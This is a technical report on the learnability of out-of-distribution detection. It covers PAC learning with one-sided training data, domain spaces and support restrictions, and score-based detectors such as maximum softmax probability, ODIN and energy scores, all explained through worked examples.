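# Out-of-distribution detection as a learning problem: domains, detectors, ID risk and OOD risk

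## Learning to recognise inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning system comes from the same source as the system's training data. Inputs from that source are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. Systems need OOD detection when they are used outside the laboratory, where a hospital may have a different scanner from the one that produced the training images, or a car may drive into weather that its training footage never included. The detector has to recognise such inputs even though it is trained only on ID data.

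Consider a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs. For each photograph, it outputs a probability for cat and a probability for dog, which add up to one. It does the same for a photograph of an aeroplane, because it has no output for "neither". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why we can't always detect the aeroplane by checking whether the two probabilities are nearly equal. Training tunes the network to the features that separate cats from dogs. An aeroplane photograph may happen to contain some of those features, in which case the classifier labels it a dog, say, with high confidence.

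In a harder test, they trained an image network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. They used a common detector that measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes. When given one image from a training class and one of a dog, the detector scored the dog as farther from the training classes in about 54% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned the features that distinguish them.

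The classifier has no way to return "I don't know", which Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, treats as the right response to a request that a model cannot handle. An OOD detector supplies that answer. The simplest detector only decides whether to accept an input as ID or flag it as OOD, ignoring whether it shows a cat or a dog. This looks like any other two-way classification task, and most of learning theory's thorough account of such tasks applies to it. One step fails, and it is easier to see after going through the whole account.

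### The standard account of learning

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) starts with the example of a visitor to an island who wants to predict from colour and softness whether a papaya will taste good. The visitor has tasted some papayas and noted the results. The theory assumes a probability distribution D, unknown to the visitor, over pairs (x, y), where x describes a papaya and y is 1 if it is tasty and 0 if not. The training sample consists of m independent draws from D, and future papayas also come from D.

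A predictor, or hypothesis, is a function h that assigns 0 or 1 to every x. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of h is its expected loss on a fresh draw from D, which for this loss is the probability of a mistake. We can't compute the risk without knowing D, but we can compute the training error, which is the share of the m examples that h gets wrong. The sample is informative about the risk because, for any h fixed in advance, the training error averaged over all possible samples equals the risk.

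Training error can be a poor estimate of risk when the learner picks h after looking at the sample. For example, a rule that memorises the tasted papayas and labels every other papaya bad has a training error of zero, but if half of all papayas are tasty and no two are exactly alike, it is wrong half the time. The usual solution is to fix a hypothesis class H beforehand, such as all rectangles in the colour–softness plane, and choose h only from that class. A small class keeps the training error close to the risk but may contain no good predictor, while a richer class is more likely to contain one but can have a training error far from the risk.

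Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, turns this into a guarantee. David Haussler gave it its "agnostic" form in 1992, which assumes nothing about whether H contains a good predictor. A class H is agnostic PAC learnable if there are an algorithm and a function m(ε, δ) such that the following holds for every accuracy ε and failure probability δ between 0 and 1, and for every distribution D. Given at least m(ε, δ) independent examples from D, the algorithm returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor h with

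risk(h) ≤ (lowest risk of any predictor in H) + ε.

The required sample size does not depend on the distribution D, so the visitor can know how many papayas to taste without knowing how papayas vary on the island.

H must be restricted in some way. By the no-free-lunch theorem, for any learning algorithm and any sample size below half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution for which a perfect predictor exists, but the algorithm has a probability of at least 1/7 of choosing a predictor with risk at least 1/8. A restricted H can still be infinite, because what matters is how flexibly its predictors can label points. H shatters a finite set of points if its predictors produce every possible assignment of 0s and 1s to them, and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of H is the size of the largest set it shatters.

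A threshold predictor on a line outputs 1 below some number a and 0 from a upwards. A single point can get either label, depending on which side of it a falls. Two points cannot get every labelling, because a threshold that gives 0 to the left point also gives 0 to the right one. The class of thresholds therefore has VC dimension 1, although it is infinite. Intervals, which output 1 between two end points and 0 outside, have VC dimension 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. For two-way classification with the 0–1 loss, a class of predictors is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. This result goes back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1970.

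The proof for thresholds is short. Suppose some threshold a* labels everything correctly, and consider two stretches of the line, one just below a* and one just above, that each carry probability ε. If the sample has a point in each stretch, any threshold that fits the sample lies between those two points, and its risk is at most ε. All m examples miss a given stretch with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm), so the chance that they miss at least one of the two is at most 2e^(−εm). Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David conclude that log(2/δ)/ε examples are enough, which is 74 when ε = δ = 0.05.

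### Training data on one side only

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, describe their OOD detection setup as broadly equivalent to PAC learning in which a filter has removed all the data with one of the two labels before training. The training sample comes only from the in-distribution (ID) data, while the test inputs come from a mixture of the ID distribution and an OOD one.

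Training error, the share of training examples that a detector flags, still estimates the ID risk, which is the probability that the detector will flag a new ID input. The training examples provide no information about the OOD risk, which is the probability that it will accept an OOD input. A detector that accepts every input has zero training error on any sample but catches no OOD inputs, and training error alone gives no basis for choosing a different detector.

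More ID training data does not help. Suppose that the same ID distribution could occur with either of two OOD distributions. The training samples have the same probabilities in both cases, so the learner cannot tell which case it is in, and the detector it chooses must work in both.

In the threshold example, knowing where the OOD inputs lie can make up for having no OOD data. The learner now gets examples only from below a*. Suppose we also know that every OOD input lies above every ID input. Then the learner can accept everything up to the largest training value and flag the rest. This rule never accepts an OOD input. By the same calculation as before, except that the examples have to hit only one stretch instead of two, log(1/δ)/ε examples keep the ID risk within ε. For ε = δ = 0.05 that is 60 examples, fewer than in the fully labelled problem. But if the OOD inputs lie below the ID range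 instead, the same rule accepts all of them, even though its training error is still zero.

So the learner succeeded because of a fact about where OOD inputs can lie, and that fact did not come from the sample. Supervised learning can work for any distribution D if the hypothesis class has finite VC dimension, but OOD detection also requires restricting the distributions. The theory does this by specifying a domain space, the set of ID–OOD pairs that the learner must handle.

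### Support and density

Stating such restrictions exactly requires a term for where a distribution puts its probability. The support of a distribution is the set of points whose neighbourhoods all have positive probability. For the uniform distribution on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, the support includes 0 and 1, because any neighbourhood of either point contains an interval of numbers between them.

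A density carries more information, because it describes how concentrated the probability is as well as where it lies. It is a function whose integral over a region is the probability of that region. For example, the uniform distribution on [0, 1] has density 1 on that interval, while the uniform distribution on [0, 4] has density 1/4. A density is defined relative to some measure of size, usually length, area or volume. A distribution concentrated on a few points has no density relative to length, but it has one relative to a measure that counts points.

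Two distributions have disjoint supports if their supports share no point. They overlap if their densities, taken relative to a common measure, are both positive on a set of positive measure. Some pairs of distributions meet neither condition. The supports of the uniform distributions on [0, 1] and [1, 2] share the point 1, but the distributions do not overlap because a single point has length zero. Two distributions can even have the same support without overlapping. Suppose the ID distribution puts all its probability on the rational numbers between 0 and 1, giving each a positive probability, and the OOD distribution is uniform on [0, 1]. Both supports are [0, 1], but a uniform draw is rational with probability zero, so a detector that accepts rational numbers and flags everything else has zero ID risk and zero OOD risk.

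An input with low density under the ID distribution is not necessarily OOD. A hairless cat is rare in a collection of cat photographs, so its ID density is low, but it comes from the same source as the other cats. Li and colleagues separate OOD detection from anomaly and outlier detection because an anomaly, which differs markedly from other data points, can occur without any change of distribution.

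### Where the setup came from

Statisticians have studied anomalies and outliers for many decades. Novelty detection and open-set recognition are closer to out-of-distribution detection. In one-class novelty detection, the training data form a single known class, and the task is to notice anything that does not belong to it. In open-set recognition, which Walter Scheirer and colleagues proposed in 2013, a classifier must sort inputs among several known classes and also recognise inputs from classes absent from training. In deep learning, where the subject is newer, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed in 2016 to use a classifier's highest class probability as a simple baseline score. Many other detectors followed, with little theory behind them.

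Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*, gave the first generalisation bound for open-set learning that did not need test data during training. They defined separate risks for known and unknown classes and combined them with a weight α. Because they had no sample from the unknown classes, they used an auxiliary distribution that also covers regions where the known classes have no probability. They assumed, among other things, that some predictor in the hypothesis class separates known from unknown inputs perfectly. Under these assumptions, the excess risk shrinks at close to 1/√n for n training examples, about the same rate as in ordinary supervised learning. Their definition of learnability is only "almost" agnostic, because it allows a small extra error, fixed in advance, that more data need not remove, and a sample size that may depend on the distribution.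 They listed full agnostic learnability as an open problem.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) considered the 2021 assumptions very strong and impractical, although the two papers share a lead author. They asked instead which combinations of domain space and hypothesis class make OOD detection learnable, and looked for conditions both necessary and sufficient. The ordinary agnostic guarantee holds for all distributions at once; they proved that OOD detection has no such guarantee, except for trivial hypothesis classes. Their setup covers one-class novelty detection when there is a single known class and open-set recognition when there are more. The journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), adds a parallel theory for AUC, the probability that a random ID input scores above a random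 OOD one, with ties counting one half.

In 2025, Garov and Chaudhuri simplified the setup by dropping the class labels, so that a domain is just a pair of distributions. This widens what can count as OOD. In the 2022 version an OOD input belongs to a class absent from training, but under the newer definition a cartoon of a cat can be OOD for a detector trained on photographs of cats, if the cartoons come from a separate distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri also distinguish two strengths of learnability. The stronger requires one sample size that works for every domain, while the weaker lets the learner use more examples in some domains than in others.

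Papers also label ID and OOD inputs differently. With one known class, Fang and colleagues label ID inputs 1 and OOD inputs 2. With K known classes, they label OOD inputs K + 1. Garov and Chaudhuri label ID inputs 1 and OOD inputs 0. In this report, a detector outputs 1 to accept an input as ID and 0 to flag it as OOD.

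## Domains and domain spaces: what the learner must be ready for

A domain is a pair of distributions over the same set of inputs: D_in, which produces the ID inputs, and D_out, which produces the OOD inputs. All training examples come from D_in. At test time a share α of the inputs, the OOD probability, comes from D_out, so a test input is a draw from the mixture

D_α = (1 − α)·D_in + α·D_out.

Suppose D_in is uniform on [0, 1], D_out is uniform on [2, 3] and α is 0.2. Every training example lies between 0 and 1, while about one test input in five lies between 2 and 3. Each test input has a hidden label, 1 if it came from D_in and 0 if it came from D_out, and the detector has to predict that label from the input alone. If both distributions could produce the same number, that number might be ID on one draw and OOD on the next.

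The learner sees a sample from D_in and knows the domain space, the set of domains it might face, but not which of them it actually faces. Usually it doesn't know α either, because its sample contains no OOD inputs and so can't show how common they will be later. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish between α being fixed and known, fixed but unknown, and free to take any value. Their definitions assume a known α, but they prove that this assumption makes no difference to learnability in the realizable case, where the hypothesis class contains near-perfect detectors for every domain.

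Knowing the domain space can help the learner infer where OOD inputs lie. Suppose the space contains three domains. In domain A, ID inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and OOD inputs on [2, 3]. Domain B swaps the two. In domain C, ID inputs are uniform on [0, 3] and OOD inputs on [4, 5]. A single training example at 0.4 rules out B, because B's ID inputs all lie in [2, 3]. C remains possible, but under C each example has a one-third chance of falling in [0, 1], so ten examples would all fall there with probability 1 in 59,049. Ten such examples are therefore strong evidence for A, and so for OOD inputs lying in [2, 3], even though the training data contains no OOD inputs.

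The domain space assigns no probabilities to its domains. A learner has to do well in every domain, including far-fetched ones, as if an adversary chose the domain after seeing the learning algorithm.

### With and without class labels

Fang and colleagues define a domain as a labelled mixture of an ID distribution and an OOD distribution. Each ID input has a class label from 1 to K, and all OOD inputs share the label K + 1. The mixing proportion α is part of the domain, so mixing the same two distributions in different proportions gives different domains. The learner receives labelled training examples and must return a classifier that predicts the class of an ID input and K + 1 for an OOD input. Garov and Chaudhuri drop the class labels and keep α outside the domain.

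Dropping the labels does little harm when the ID and OOD supports are disjoint. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that one can then learn a detector and an ordinary classifier separately, and use the classifier to label whatever the detector accepts. This can fail when the supports overlap. In their example, two equally common ID classes and the OOD inputs are all uniform on [0, 1], and α is 0.4. At every point an input is more likely to be ID than OOD, so the best detector accepts everything. The classifier can do no better than chance, because the two classes are indistinguishable. The combination is wrong on all the OOD inputs and half the ID inputs, or 70% of all inputs, whereas flagging everything as OOD is wrong on only 60%.

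Labels can also provide information about the OOD inputs. Suppose ID inputs are always uniform on [0, 2], and OOD inputs fall in the lower half of that range if every training label is 1 and in the upper half if every label is 2. A learner can then use the labels to determine which half the OOD inputs fall in, which it could not do from the training inputs alone.

### Why "anything else" is too much to ask

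Without a domain space, OOD could mean everything that isn't ID. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines OOD inputs this way, as the part of the input space that remains after removing the ID inputs. The equivalent for distributions would be to let D_out be any distribution other than D_in, and the learner could then rule none of them out from what it observes.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that this version of the task is impossible even for a detector built with exact knowledge of D_in. Their detector computes a score from a single input and compares it with a threshold. Because many inputs usually share the same score, one can construct a different distribution by shifting probability among inputs with equal scores, which leaves the distribution of scores unchanged.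 At any threshold, the detector flags the same share of these OOD inputs as of ID inputs, which is no better than guessing.

For example, let D_in be the roll of a fair die, and let the score of a face be its probability under D_in, so that every face scores 1/6. A loaded die that always lands on six also scores 1/6 on every roll, so the detector can't tell the two dice apart. We could instead use a score that is low for six and high for the other faces. This catches the loaded die, but it also flags sixes from the fair die, and it can't distinguish the fair die from one that lands on six a sixth of the time and on one the rest of the time. By the theorem, every detector misses some OOD distribution, though not necessarily the same one, so whoever sets the task has to specify which OOD distributions matter.

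*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou et al., 2025) also treats detection against arbitrary OOD distributions as ill-posed, so it defines the task without D_out. The goal is to recover the support of D_in and flag every input outside it, since such an input is OOD whatever D_out is. Under this definition, accepting a six from the loaded die is not a failure, because the fair die can also roll a six. The drawback is that an input from another source counts as ID whenever it falls inside the ID support. A domain space can have much the same effect if it admits only domains whose ID and OOD supports are disjoint, because the detector that accepts exactly the ID support is then correct in each of them. The learner still has to infer that support from a finite sample.

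People who build detectors already restrict what data they expect the detector to face, usually without writing the restriction down. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a "not-hotdog" detector that should flag steaks, rice, cats and dogs. Its designers assume that every image will be realistic, so they don't consider sketches. A domain space makes this kind of assumption part of the problem statement.

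### Five domain spaces

Fang and colleagues build α into the domain, so a carelessly chosen domain space could reveal it. If the space's only domain had α = 0.2, the learner would know in advance that one test input in five is OOD. They therefore work with "priori-unknown" spaces. If such a space contains a domain, it also contains every other mixture of the same two distributions, for all α from 0 up to but not including 1. Any domain space can be made priori-unknown by adding the missing mixtures. Fang and colleagues single out five priori-unknown spaces.

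The smallest domain space is the single-distribution space, which has one ID distribution, one OOD distribution and every value of α. For instance, ID inputs might be uniform on [0, 1] and OOD inputs uniform on [2, 3]. Only α is unknown, but learning can still fail if the two distributions overlap.

At the other extreme, the total space contains every domain. It includes domains where ID and OOD inputs are both uniform on [0, 1], so no detector could separate them.

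The separate space contains every domain whose ID and OOD supports are disjoint. The pair [0, 1] and [2, 3] belongs to it, but [0, 1] and [1, 2] does not, because both supports contain the point 1. The supports need no minimum gap, so if the ID support is [0, 1], OOD inputs may start at 1.000001. OOD inputs may also lie between ID inputs. For example, if the ID inputs are uniform on [0, 0.4] and [0.6, 1], the OOD distribution may put all its probability on 0.5.

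A finite-ID-distribution space contains finitely many ID distributions but may contain infinitely many OOD distributions. For example, the ID distribution might be uniform on [0, 1] or uniform on [5, 6], while the OOD distribution can be any distribution. Fang and colleagues motivate this kind of space by noting that people develop detectors with a limited collection of ID datasets, such as CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and ImageNet. Treating each dataset as a distribution is a simplification, since a dataset is only a sample.

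The density-based space depends on a measure μ of the size of regions, such as length, and a constant b. For every domain in the space, the equal mixture of D_in and D_out must have a density relative to μ between 1/b and b throughout the support of μ. For example, if μ is length on [0, 1] and b = 2, the average of the ID and OOD densities must lie between 1/2 and 2 everywhere on that interval. ID inputs uniform on [0, 0.5] and OOD inputs uniform on [0.5, 1] qualify, because the average is 1 throughout. Two identical uniform distributions on [0, 1] also qualify, because overlap is allowed. ID inputs on [0, 0.4] and OOD inputs on [0.6, 1] do not qualify, because the average is zero between 0.4 and 0.6.

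The lower bound means that every part of the input range must be reasonably common under at least one of the two distributions. If a stretch of length 0.1 has no ID probability, at least 10% of OOD inputs must fall there. The bound therefore lets the learner use a lack of training examples in a region as evidence about where the OOD inputs are, which it couldn't get from the sample alone.

### Restrictions on geometry and density

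Garov and Chaudhuri build their domain spaces from separate restrictions that can be combined. A domain space satisfies a restriction if every domain in it does. The table lists each restriction with a domain on the line that meets it and one that breaks it.

| Restriction | Condition | Meets it | Breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | The ID and OOD supports share no point | ID uniform on [0, 1], OOD uniform on [2, 3] | ID uniform on [0, 1], OOD uniform on [1, 2] |
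| Supports more than τ apart | The distance between the supports exceeds τ | ID uniform on [0, 1], OOD uniform on [2, 3], with τ = 0.5 | The same domain with τ = 1, because the distance is exactly 1 |
| Bounded ID support | The diameter of the ID support is below R | ID uniform on [0, 1], with R = 2 | A normal ID distribution, for any R |
| Convex ID support | The ID support contains the segment between any two of its points | ID uniform on [0, 1] | ID uniform on [0, 1] and [2, 3] together |
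| Absolutely continuous ID distribution | D_in has a density relative to length | ID uniform on [0, 1] | Half the ID probability on the point 0.5, the rest uniform on [0, 1] |
| Hölder-continuous density | Between points a distance d apart, the density changes by at most C·d^γ | A density that rises steadily from 0 at 0 to 1 at 1 and falls back to 0 at 2, with C = γ = 1 | A uniform density on [0, 1], which jumps at both ends |

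The constants τ, R, C and γ belong to the domain space as a whole, and the learner knows them. For example, suppose ID inputs are uniform on [0, 1] in every domain, while OOD inputs are uniform on [1.1, 2] in the first domain, [1.01, 2] in the second, [1.001, 2] in the third and so on. The ID and OOD supports are disjoint in every domain, but the gap between them shrinks toward zero, so the space is not τ-far for any τ > 0.

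Convexity lets the learner infer that points between its training examples are also in the ID support. If the ID support is an interval and there are training examples at 0.2 and 0.9, then the support contains everything from 0.2 to 0.9. If the ID and OOD supports are disjoint, none of those points can be OOD. In higher dimensions, the same reasoning applies to the convex hull of the training examples, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all.

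The Hölder condition, which Garov and Chaudhuri apply either to the ID density or to the OOD density, has a similar effect near each example. Suppose the OOD density satisfies it with C = γ = 1 and the supports are disjoint. The OOD density is zero at a training example, so it is at most d at distance d. OOD inputs can still come arbitrarily close to the example, but the chance that an OOD input lands within 0.1 of it is at most 0.01.

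Garov and Chaudhuri say that most standard distributions, such as the normal, beta and exponential, have Hölder-continuous densities for suitable parameters. But the exponential doesn't meet their own definition, which applies to the whole real line, because its density jumps from zero to a positive value at 0. Distributions whose densities have such jumps generally fail the condition, even simple ones.

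### Far-OOD and near-OOD

Practitioners call inputs far-OOD when they look nothing like the training data and near-OOD when they closely resemble it. Fang and colleagues formally define a domain space as τ-far-OOD if the ID and OOD supports are more than τ apart in every domain. Near-OOD has no matching definition. Garov and Chaudhuri use it for detection without the τ-far assumption, which includes both domains where ID and OOD overlap and spaces like the sequence above, where the gaps shrink towards zero.

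Formally, "far" and "near" describe a domain space and a choice of τ, not an individual input. They also depend on how we measure distance. Rescaling pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 divides every distance between images by 255, and distances between a neural network's internal features may have little to do with distances between pixels. Garov and Chaudhuri expect ID and OOD data to be separated when they differ in class or style, or once a suitably trained network has converted the inputs to features. This expectation is empirical and doesn't follow from the definition.

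A pair of datasets can be near-OOD in the practitioner's sense and still have no overlap. Among the benchmark pairs that Fang and colleagues list, CIFAR-10 against MNIST counts as far-OOD because photographs and handwritten digits differ in both content and style. MNIST against Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, counts as near-OOD. Yet Zhang and colleagues think it reasonable that these two have disjoint supports, since nobody would expect a digit to appear among the clothing images, however many one drew.

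### New classes, new styles and rare inputs

Another near-OOD pair on the list is CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Both consist of small colour photographs, but CIFAR-10 has classes for dogs and trucks, while CIFAR-100 has classes for wolves and pickup trucks. The formalism treats CIFAR-10 as a sample from D_in and CIFAR-100 as a sample from D_out, so every CIFAR-100 image is OOD by designation. If we swap the roles, the dogs become OOD and the wolves become ID.

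The designation doesn't determine whether the two distributions overlap. For example, a blurred photograph of a wolf might also have occurred as a photograph of a dog. We can't settle this by checking that the two datasets have no image in common, because the distributions also cover images that nobody has collected yet. Researchers have disagreed even about CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which look much easier to separate. Some models that estimate the probability of an image assign higher values to SVHN's house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images they were trained on, and some researchers inferred that house numbers lie within the CIFAR-10 distribution. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that the models estimate the distribution badly, which seems the more natural explanation. I am less sure that the supports are disjoint for wolves and dogs, and Fang and colleagues warn that some near-OOD tasks may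 involve overlap.

Where the ID and OOD distributions overlap, the hidden label is partly random. Garov and Chaudhuri observe that predicting it there makes little sense, because a downstream classifier will treat two identical images alike wherever they came from.

Yang and colleagues distinguish semantic shift, in which new classes appear, from covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but the classes stay the same. A cartoon of a cat is a covariate shift for a system trained on photographs of cats. According to their survey, OOD detection is mainly about semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes and points out that OOD benchmarks do not specify which one they are meant to capture. Both can matter in practice. A driving system may encounter its first bicycle, or familiar objects at night,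 when its performance is likely to drop.

Formally, a cartoon cat can be OOD only in the version without class labels. In the version with labels, it isn't ID either if D_in produces only photographs, so it falls outside the test mixture and the theory gives no guarantee about how a detector will handle it. Without labels, we could instead include cartoons in D_in, which would make them ID, but the training sample would then contain cartoons too.

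Many users want a detector that accepts the cartoon even though it was trained only on photographs, and neither version can express this goal. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proposes it and calls such inputs "covariate-shifted ID". In its experiments, leading detectors relied too heavily on changes in appearance and tended to flag familiar classes that looked unfamiliar. The domains defined here have only two distributions, and stating the goal formally would require a third, for inputs that the detector should accept but that the training distribution does not produce.

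The learner may never have seen a rare ID input, such as a hairless cat. If one ID photograph in a thousand shows a hairless cat, a sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing none. Whether the learner can then accept hairless cats safely depends on the domain space. If the ID support is convex and hairless cats lie between other cats in the input space, they fall within the support. If the domain space also contains a domain in which hairless cats are OOD, flagging them may be prudent, and would raise one false alarm per thousand ID inputs.

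In ordinary usage, we would probably just call the hairless cat unusual. Ordinary usage differs more sharply from the formalism on inputs that look entirely normal. In the formalism, a six from the loaded die is OOD, even though a fair die often lands on six too.

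## Detectors and hypothesis classes

Garov and Chaudhuri identify a two-way detector with the set of inputs it accepts, since that set determines the detector. On the line, for instance, the interval [0, 1] is the detector that accepts every point in [0, 1] and rejects all others. With three possible inputs, there are 2³ = 8 detectors, one for each subset. Such a detector always gives the same answer for the same input, regardless of the other test inputs.

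The largest hypothesis class contains every subset of the inputs. In practice, the detector usually comes from a neural network that must also classify ID inputs, and this leads to several other forms.

### Detectors that also classify

If there are K ID classes, a single classifier with K + 1 outputs can both classify ID inputs and detect OOD inputs, using the last output for OOD. The networks that Fang and colleagues study compute K + 1 numbers for each input and return the label of the largest.

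The boundaries between classes and the boundary between ID and OOD then come from the same computation, which can restrict the detector. If the inputs lie on a line, K = 2, and each of the three numbers is a linear function of the input, then the inputs for which the OOD number is largest form a single interval. This classifier therefore can't accept [0, 1] and flag the inputs on both sides, although a network with hidden layers can.

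The alternative is to keep the two jobs apart. A two-way detector h_b decides whether to accept the input, and an ordinary classifier h_in then labels whatever it accepts:

h(x) = h_in(x) if h_b(x) = 1, and h(x) = K + 1 if h_b(x) = 0.

Fang and colleagues write H_in • H_b for the class of all such combinations of an ID classifier from H_in and a two-way detector from H_b. Ten classifiers and five detectors give up to 50 combinations. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) uses this arrangement, running each accepted image through the original, unchanged classifier. The arrangement is convenient, but the best detector and the best classifier may work badly together where ID and OOD inputs overlap.

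### Scores and thresholds

Most practical detectors compute a score for each input and accept it if the score is at least some threshold λ. Three common scores use the classifier's logits, the K real numbers f_1, …, f_K that it computes for each input. Softmax converts the logits into class probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials.

The oldest of the three scores is the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability:

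MSP = max_k exp(f_k) / Σ_c exp(f_c).

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) of a classifier with K classes lies between 1/K and 1, so a useful threshold does too. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, warn against reading the MSP as the chance that the classifier is right. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the MSP averaged 91%. But most real digits scored higher, and a digit outscored a noise image in about 90% of pairs. A detector can therefore work with misleading probabilities, as long as in-distribution inputs usually score higher than OOD inputs.

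Liang and colleagues divide the logits by a temperature T > 0 first:

MSP_T = max_k exp(f_k/T) / Σ_c exp(f_c/T).

The network is trained at temperature T = 1, and T is raised afterwards, which makes the softmax probabilities more even. With two classes, this never changes which of two inputs scores higher, but with three or more it can. At T = 1, logits (2, 0, 0) give a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.787, and (2, 1, −5) give 0.731. At T = 10 the order reverses, with scores of 0.379 and 0.416. At high temperatures, the order depends on how far the largest logit exceeds the average logit, and that gap is twice as large for the second input.

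Their full method, ODIN, also adjusts each image slightly to raise its score, which tends to raise the scores of ID images more. In one test, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, ODIN reduced the share of OOD images accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%. However, they chose the temperature and the size of the adjustment using 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, which a learner in the formal setup doesn't have. They report that the choice of OOD images for this tuning seemed to matter little.

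The third score is the energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced:

energy score = T · log Σ_c exp(f_c/T).

Liu and colleagues define energy with the opposite sign, so ID inputs should have low energy. With the sign used here, a high score means "accept", as it does for the other two scores.

An input with logits (2, 1, 0) and another with logits (−3, −4, −5) both have an MSP of about 0.665, because subtracting 5 from every logit divides every exponential in the softmax by the same factor. Their energy scores at T = 1 differ, at about 2.41 and −2.59. With thresholds of 0.6 for the MSP and 1 for the energy score, the softmax detector accepts both inputs, while the energy detector flags the second.

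At T = 1 the two scores are related by

log MSP = (largest logit) − (energy score).

For the first input this is 2 − 2.41 = −0.41, the logarithm of 0.665. Liu and colleagues argue that ID inputs tend to have both a large top logit and a high energy score, so the subtraction removes much of the information that could distinguish them from OOD inputs. In their example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number have MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. They also tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on six OOD datasets, again accepting 95% of ID images. Using the energy score instead of the MSP reduced the average share of OOD images accepted from 51% to 33%, but for images of textures the AUC fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

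A low training loss also does not guarantee that ID inputs get high energy scores. The usual classification loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same number to all the logits of an input leaves the loss unchanged. That number can differ from input to input, so the energy scores can change by any amount without affecting the loss. Liu and colleagues argue that training pushes the energy scores of ID inputs up, and their results suggest that it often does.

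Other scores use the largest logit, which would be 2 and −3 in the example above, or the distance from an input's internal features to those of its k-th nearest neighbour. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists both.

Liu and colleagues set the threshold using ID data, so that the detector accepts a high fraction of ID inputs, such as 95%. This controls the ID risk but not the OOD risk, which depends on how many OOD inputs score above the same threshold. Valdenegro-Toro gives an example in which no threshold works perfectly. A network is trained on handwritten digits, and the score is the entropy of its predicted probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. Some digits have high entropy and some images of clothing have low entropy, although a person could easily tell them apart.

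### What a hypothesis class allows

The same score can produce very different hypothesis classes, depending on what the learner can change. If the network is already trained and only the threshold varies, the detectors behave like thresholds on a line, so their VC dimension is at most 1. Fang and colleagues instead fix the threshold and the shape of the network and let all its weights vary, which gives a much richer class.

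The VC dimension applies to functions with two outputs, so for classifiers with K + 1 outputs, Fang and colleagues first merge the K class labels into a single label, "accept", and then take the VC dimension of the resulting detectors. This measures how flexibly the hypothesis class can separate ID from OOD, not how well it can tell ID classes apart. For example, a hypothesis class might contain every way of sorting images into ten categories but no function that flags an image as OOD. After merging, it contains a single detector, which accepts everything, so its VC dimension is 0. Merging the labels in H_in • H_b gives back H_b.

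For some of their results, Fang and colleagues also assume that for every possible input, the class contains a detector that flags it. Different detectors may flag different inputs, but a single detector that flags everything is also enough. The class of detectors that accept everything below some threshold a satisfies the assumption, because we can set a below any given input. So does the class of detectors that each accept a ball, because we can choose a ball that excludes the input. A class fails the assumption if all its detectors accept [0, 1], because none of them flags an input in that interval.

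The score-based network classes also satisfy this assumption. We can make all the logits equal by setting the last layer's weights to zero, so that the MSP is 1/K and falls below the threshold for every input. For the energy score, we can instead make all the logits very negative. The assumption excludes classes in which every detector labels some particular input as ID. With the remaining classes, the learner needs a reason beyond the choice of class to accept an input.

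### Why a smaller class does not supply the missing information

As in supervised learning, a small hypothesis class prevents the learner from memorising its sample. For instance, a detector that accepts a half-line can't accept the training examples and flag everything between them, and with enough data its training error is close to its ID risk.

A learner may be unable to choose a detector even when the class contains only two. For example, if ID inputs are uniform on [0, 1], a detector that accepts everything below 1.5 and one that accepts everything both fit every ID sample. A single labelled OOD example at 2 would separate them.

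We could tell the learner to prefer the smallest accepted set that fits the sample, but whether this works depends on which domains are possible. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, study the closely related problem of a learner that sees only positive examples but must classify both positive and negative inputs correctly. They assume that some member of the hypothesis class labels every input correctly. In OOD detection terms, the class then also describes the domain space, since the only possible domains are those that some member separates perfectly.

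Under this assumption, the learner can accept an input exactly when every member of the class consistent with the sample accepts it. The correct detector is one of those members, so the learner never accepts an OOD input, though it may flag too many ID inputs. Ben-David and colleagues recount a result from the 1980s that learning is possible exactly when the class of all finite intersections of accepted sets has finite VC dimension, provided the learner may output a detector outside the original class.

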